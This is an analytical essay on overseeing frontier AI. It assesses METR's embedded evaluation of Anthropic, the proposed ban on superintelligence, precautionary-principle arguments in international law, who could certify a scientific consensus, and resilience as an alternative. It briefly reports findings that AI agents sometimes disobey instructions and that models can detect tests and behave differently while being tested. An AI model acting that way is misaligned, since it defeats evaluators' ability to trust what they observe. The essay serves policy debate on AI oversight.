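Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it isn't independent enough, it has too few people, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has.

The first objection concerns personal ties more than money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a company would generally have a conflict of interest in auditing it. By that standard, METR might have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

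The ties have not kept METR from publishing criticism. It rejected Anthropic's evidence in May, objected to the wording of the August report and told readers how much the company had redacted. Outsiders cannot know whether it softened or dropped other criticisms. People who understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them are likely to know people who build them, so a strict ban on social ties might leave few competent evaluators. METR could more easily rotate its staff between the companies it assesses and keep people with close friends at a developer off that developer's assessment.

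The second objection is easier to check against the record. METR had the equivalent of two and a half people study one question for eleven weeks and still could not answer it precisely. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check safety practices, report incidents and assess how the company trains its models. Six people can examine at most a sample of that work. METR now has money to hire more people, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

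Numbers would not fix every weakness. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access. Other researchers cannot repeat METR's November analysis because they don't have the data.

The third objection is the most serious, and it exposes the main flaw in Amodei's comparison with banks. A bank cannot lawfully send its examiners home or refuse them its records, and the examiners' agency can order the bank to change its practices. METR, however, works at Anthropic by invitation. During the study, Anthropic could refuse METR's requests for information, and it cancelled one planned check. If Anthropic expelled METR, METR could tell the public, and Anthropic would look bad shortly after promising openness. But Anthropic also accepted bad publicity in February, when it dropped its commitment to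 halt development.

Bank examiners' reports are also mostly confidential, partly because a bad one could start a run on the bank. The system can still work because the examiners' own agency reads the full findings and can act on them. The comparison with METR fails because METR has no such agency behind it. It can apply pressure only by publishing, and Anthropic controls part of what METR publishes.

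In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that it had not intended to claim to have audited anyone or to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". Amodei describes embedded evaluators as a way to verify a company's commitments, which is a bigger role than METR had claimed for itself.

Common rules could make the arrangement less dependent on one company's goodwill. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that evaluate AI, has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum levels of access, transparency and independence for third-party evaluations. Stanciuc found in September that there was still no standard for what embedded evaluators may see or must report. Such a standard could limit redactions to specific categories, let someone outside the company settle disputes about them, and require the company to explain publicly why it had cancelled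 a check.

A developer could meet such a standard and still ignore the results. Casper and his co-authors compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A law could, for example, give a developer 30 days to answer each serious finding and then let the evaluator check the repair. It could also require that the unredacted report go to a government agency with the power to act. The agency would still need enough experts to understand the report, but fewer than if it did all the testing itself.

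## The call to prohibit superintelligence until it is shown to be safe

The signers of the Statement on Superintelligence want governments to forbid superintelligence before anyone builds it, whereas evaluators such as METR examine AI systems that a company has already decided to build. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published the 30-word statement on 22 October 2025. The full text, in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

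The signers are an unusual mix. Turning Point USA, a conservative group, lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the businessmen Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Prince Harry, his wife Meghan, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. More than 29,000 people signed within days, and the Future of Life Institute has since counted 71,390 signatures.

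The proposal is a strong version of the precautionary principle applied to AI. Anyone who wanted to build superintelligence would have to persuade scientists that it was safe, and the ban would remain if the evidence was missing. The proposal goes further than most strong versions in two ways. It applies to development, whereas a drug company can create a medicine without approval and needs it only to test the medicine on people or sell it. It also requires public support, so a system that every scientist considered safe would stay banned if most people did not want it.

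Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own polling found 64% of people agreed with the call and 5% supported the status quo. The poll suggests that a ban would be popular, but it does not show how much support would be enough to end one.

### What the signers left undefined

The statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A developer can confirm that a model meets this description only after training it, but the ban is supposed to apply earlier. Progress is also uneven, so there may never be one model that everyone agrees is the first superintelligence. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) records that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning,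 rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Yet AI systems still did much worse in most of the world's languages than in English, and had trouble with physical equipment.

Officials would therefore need a trigger they could check in advance, such as the amount of computing used in training. The EU's AI Act already has such a threshold, but crossing it only brings extra duties. A ban with the same trigger would stop even a harmless model, so a badly placed threshold would do much more harm.

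Some campaigners have since called for a narrower restriction. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement. Inspectors could check how far a company relies on AI to build better AI, but they would still need to know what level of reliance is too high. METR thinks AI already accounts for most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research.

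The signers also don't say what would count as safe. Tidemark's regulators could at least debate whether to accept four bypasses in a thousand attempts. The corresponding figure for superintelligence would be something like the probability of losing control of it, and nobody knows how to measure that.

They also do not say who would judge whether a system is safe. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a declaration by Stop the Race to Replace Humans that repeats the call for a conditional ban, would require independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that may be hard to control, and the reviewers would have the authority to prohibit it. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposes that every country require AI companies to get a licence before development and again before release. Aguirre wants companies to "guarantee that systems are controllable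 and safe". Each country's licensing authority would then be the judge, and two authorities could reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

Some of this vagueness was probably needed to build a broad coalition. The organisers wanted to show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, and Bannon and Bengio might not have agreed on the details of a treaty.

### Whether international law already requires action

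The signers are asking for a new prohibition. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that states already have a legal duty to do something. Its authors, Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden, are law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Their argument has five steps:

1. Many experts fear that AI could cause human extinction, while others doubt that the threat exists. The harm would be irreversible and the science is unsettled, which is the situation the precautionary principle is meant for.
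2. The principle is part of international law. States have written it into treaties on the climate, the oceans and biodiversity, and international tribunals have applied it.
3. It extends beyond the environment. States have also used it in agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, and its original purpose was to protect people as well as nature.
4. It obliges states to act and does not merely allow them to. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states sponsoring work on the deep seabed must take precautions when there are "plausible indications of potential risks".
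5. The right to life gives this duty its content. The UN's Human Rights Committee holds that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if the threats are not imminent. In a case against Australia, it considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The European Court of Human Rights requires states to regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities.

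The professors conclude that states must regulate AI, including AI that private companies develop, and cooperate with one another in doing so.

The weakest step in the professors' argument is extending the precautionary principle from the environment to AI, as several sources in their footnotes show. In a 1998 dispute over hormones in meat, the appeal body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) wrote that outside environmental law the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". In 2006 a WTO panel found that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised it as a general principle of international law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that, in general international law, it applies only to the environment. The professors rely instead on scholars such as Philippe Sands and Jacqueline Peel, who find broad international support for it in other fields.

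The treaties on chemicals and biotechnology give less support than they seem to for the argument that precaution is a general rule. Unlike software, their subject matter is fairly close to environmental law, because they cover substances and organisms that can spread through air, water or food. They also bind states because those states agreed to them. If governments have to write precaution into each new field, they may not believe that it already applies everywhere. The professors conclude instead that a rule used in so many fields has become general. Either reading is possible until a court decides.

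The right to life avoids this problem because it covers threats of any kind, including diseases, accidents and natural disasters. But the Human Rights Committee's explicit endorsement of precaution concerns environmental damage and climate change. The European cases involved familiar hazards, such as a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes. People already knew that a reservoir could flood a town, even if they couldn't predict when. Experts disagree, however, about whether superintelligence is a hazard at all, and a court would have to decide whether human extinction is "reasonably foreseeable".

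It would also be difficult to get a ruling against the United States or China, whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The United States has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and China has never ratified the treaty that the committee oversees. The professors reply that the right to life is also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Both countries may therefore have a duty under customary law, but that doesn't give any court jurisdiction over them.

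Even a judge who accepted all five steps would not have to order a ban. The professors leave open what form regulation should take. They would like AI developers to bear the burden of proof, because developers know most about the danger, but they concede that this reading of the principle does not have enough international support. In a 2010 dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not by itself reverse the burden of proof.

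States have occasionally adopted the strong version of the precautionary principle for particular activities. Under a 1992 treaty on the North-East Atlantic, countries that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea had to report scientific studies showing that dumping would not endanger people or marine life. The treaty specified the activity, the harm and the countries that had to supply the evidence. A ban on superintelligence would need to specify the same things before anyone could enforce it.

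### Who could declare a consensus

Two international groups already summarise what scientists know about the dangers of AI. One, chaired by Bengio, produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. The second edition came out in February 2026. The report describes an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be too late to prevent the harm.

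The dilemma alone does not favour either choice, because it does not specify how harmful each mistake would be. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning. A conditional ban would let officials act without strong evidence of danger and make developers wait for strong evidence of safety before building.

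The other group is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. According to the United Nations, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them for their expertise, while also seeking a balance of regions, disciplines and sexes and considering governments' nominations. The General Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026. Their terms last three years, according to Minkara, of the UN's Washington office. No more than two members may have the same nationality, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

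The panel studies the benefits of AI as well as its risks. In its preliminary report of July 2026, it noted that AlphaFold, an AI system for biology, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and that over 3 million researchers use the results. AI has also helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that diabetes can cause. But the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, growing evidence that they sometimes do not, and a lack of reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. According to Aguirre, the panel warned in September that current safeguards were "unravelling".

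These findings are good evidence that scientists do not yet agree that superintelligence would be safe, but they do not show agreement that it would be catastrophic. The panel's remit also excludes military AI, so it could not consider a weapons programme, even one close to superintelligence.

Neither group can approve or block a system. The UN panel's members are not allowed to recommend policies, but their mandate includes recording where scientists agree and disagree. They could therefore publish a brief on whether scientists think anyone can build superintelligence safely. A government or treaty body would have to decide how to respond.

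Someone would also have to decide how broad a consensus needs to be. If only 30 of the panel's 40 members were satisfied, the wording of the Statement on Superintelligence would not settle whether to lift the ban. Precautionary rules usually let a credible minority of scientists justify a protective measure. In a 2001 asbestos case, the WTO's appeal body allowed governments to base health rules on a respected minority opinion. Under the statement, a minority might be able to keep a ban in place for as long as it was unconvinced.

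The choice of judges would be contentious too. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and signed the statement, so he would help decide whether a condition he had demanded was met. According to the United Nations, his co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, has said that the risks of AI's present course "to societies, to security, and to our species" are too high. Scientists who work for AI companies have an opposing interest. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the July report leaves unclear how the panel secures and demonstrates its independence.

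Independent scientists would still depend on developers for evidence. The panel found that government experts mostly see the test data that companies choose to share. A consensus based on selected data could be wrong even if every scientist who joined it was impartial.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that a ban would sacrifice AI's benefits. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* discusses the legal scholar John McGinnis's argument that these benefits are certain and large, while experts disagree about whether AI threatens human survival. He would wait to regulate that threat until officials know more. Sunstein's objection also applies, because a ban itself risks serious harm if superintelligence would have saved lives.

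Druzin, Boute and Ramsden reply that Sunstein himself supports precaution against a possible catastrophe when nobody can assign it a probability. But he wants regulators to choose the cheapest measure that works, so his position doesn't justify a ban if a milder measure would be enough.

Aguirre replies more directly that people can have controllable AI tools that cure diseases and advance science without superintelligence. AlphaFold supports this, because it has been useful to biologists without being good at anything else. The reply is weaker for discoveries that may need a more general system. The harm from a ban depends on how many cures are among them, and in Jones's model the prospect of saving lives can greatly raise the risk that people should accept. A temporary ban would only postpone those cures for humanity as a whole, but some patients would die before it ended.

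Another objection is that a ban would hand the lead to whoever ignored it. Unlike one company's voluntary pause, a national law would bind every company in the country, but not companies abroad. Agreement between governments looks distant. In September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, but Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

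Advocates can point out that few countries would have to agree at first. According to the United Nations, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%, so a deal between the two would cover about 90% of that computing power. A single company dominates each of several steps in making advanced chips, so inspectors could also track the supply. Aguirre proposes barring companies that break the rules from national markets. That would hurt a company that sells its models to the public, but not an army or a company that used superintelligence only for its own purposes.

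The professors think that AI will become harder to contain as the computing power needed to build it becomes easier to get. This is a reason to seek an agreement soon, but also to doubt that a ban could last for decades while scientists looked for a consensus.

The last objection is that nobody may ever be able to prove superintelligence safe. Scientists normally learn whether a machine is safe by testing it, but the ban would stop anyone from building a superintelligence to test. They would have to rely on theory and on experiments with weaker systems, which might behave differently. Even tests of the finished system might not settle the matter, because the UN panel reports that AI models can sometimes detect a test and behave differently during it.

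Supporters of the statement can answer that it requires consensus rather than proof. Engineers agree that modern airliners are safe enough to fly, although nobody can prove that one will never crash. Aguirre cannot give this answer, because his licensing plan demands a guarantee. Supporters can also say that if nobody can find good evidence that the system is safe, nobody should build it. That is consistent, but it makes the ban permanent in practice, which people who signed hoping for a safer route to superintelligence might not accept.

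### Resilience and institutional reform

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think that many critics of the AI industry focus on the wrong thing. They observe that some of its harshest critics assume, like its chief executives, that a sufficiently capable AI would overcome every obstacle in society. People who believe this will naturally see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe.

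The three researchers also expect AI to transform society and keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, and this will determine how quickly its effects are felt. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, which compared AI to electricity and the internet. In one of their examples, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find better ways to run them. Reforming trials could therefore help patients more than a more capable model would.

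They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to be able to withstand misuse and accidents. They call this resilience and consider it the most neglected defence against AI's risks. In Tidemark's case, it would mean that hospitals kept usable backups and practised running without their computers. Those measures would help against an attack by any AI system, including today's models, which a ban on superintelligence would not affect.

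The argument about slow institutions applies better to a drug company, which needs a regulator's permission, than to a criminal, who can use AI to attack hospitals without permission. Resilience works best when people can recover from an attack and prepare for the next one, but the signers of the statement worry about a loss of control from which nobody could recover.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to protecting the status quo for its own sake. They also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models. If the agents start to succeed, institutions will have less time to adapt, and the case for slowing development will be stronger even for people who put resilience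 first.
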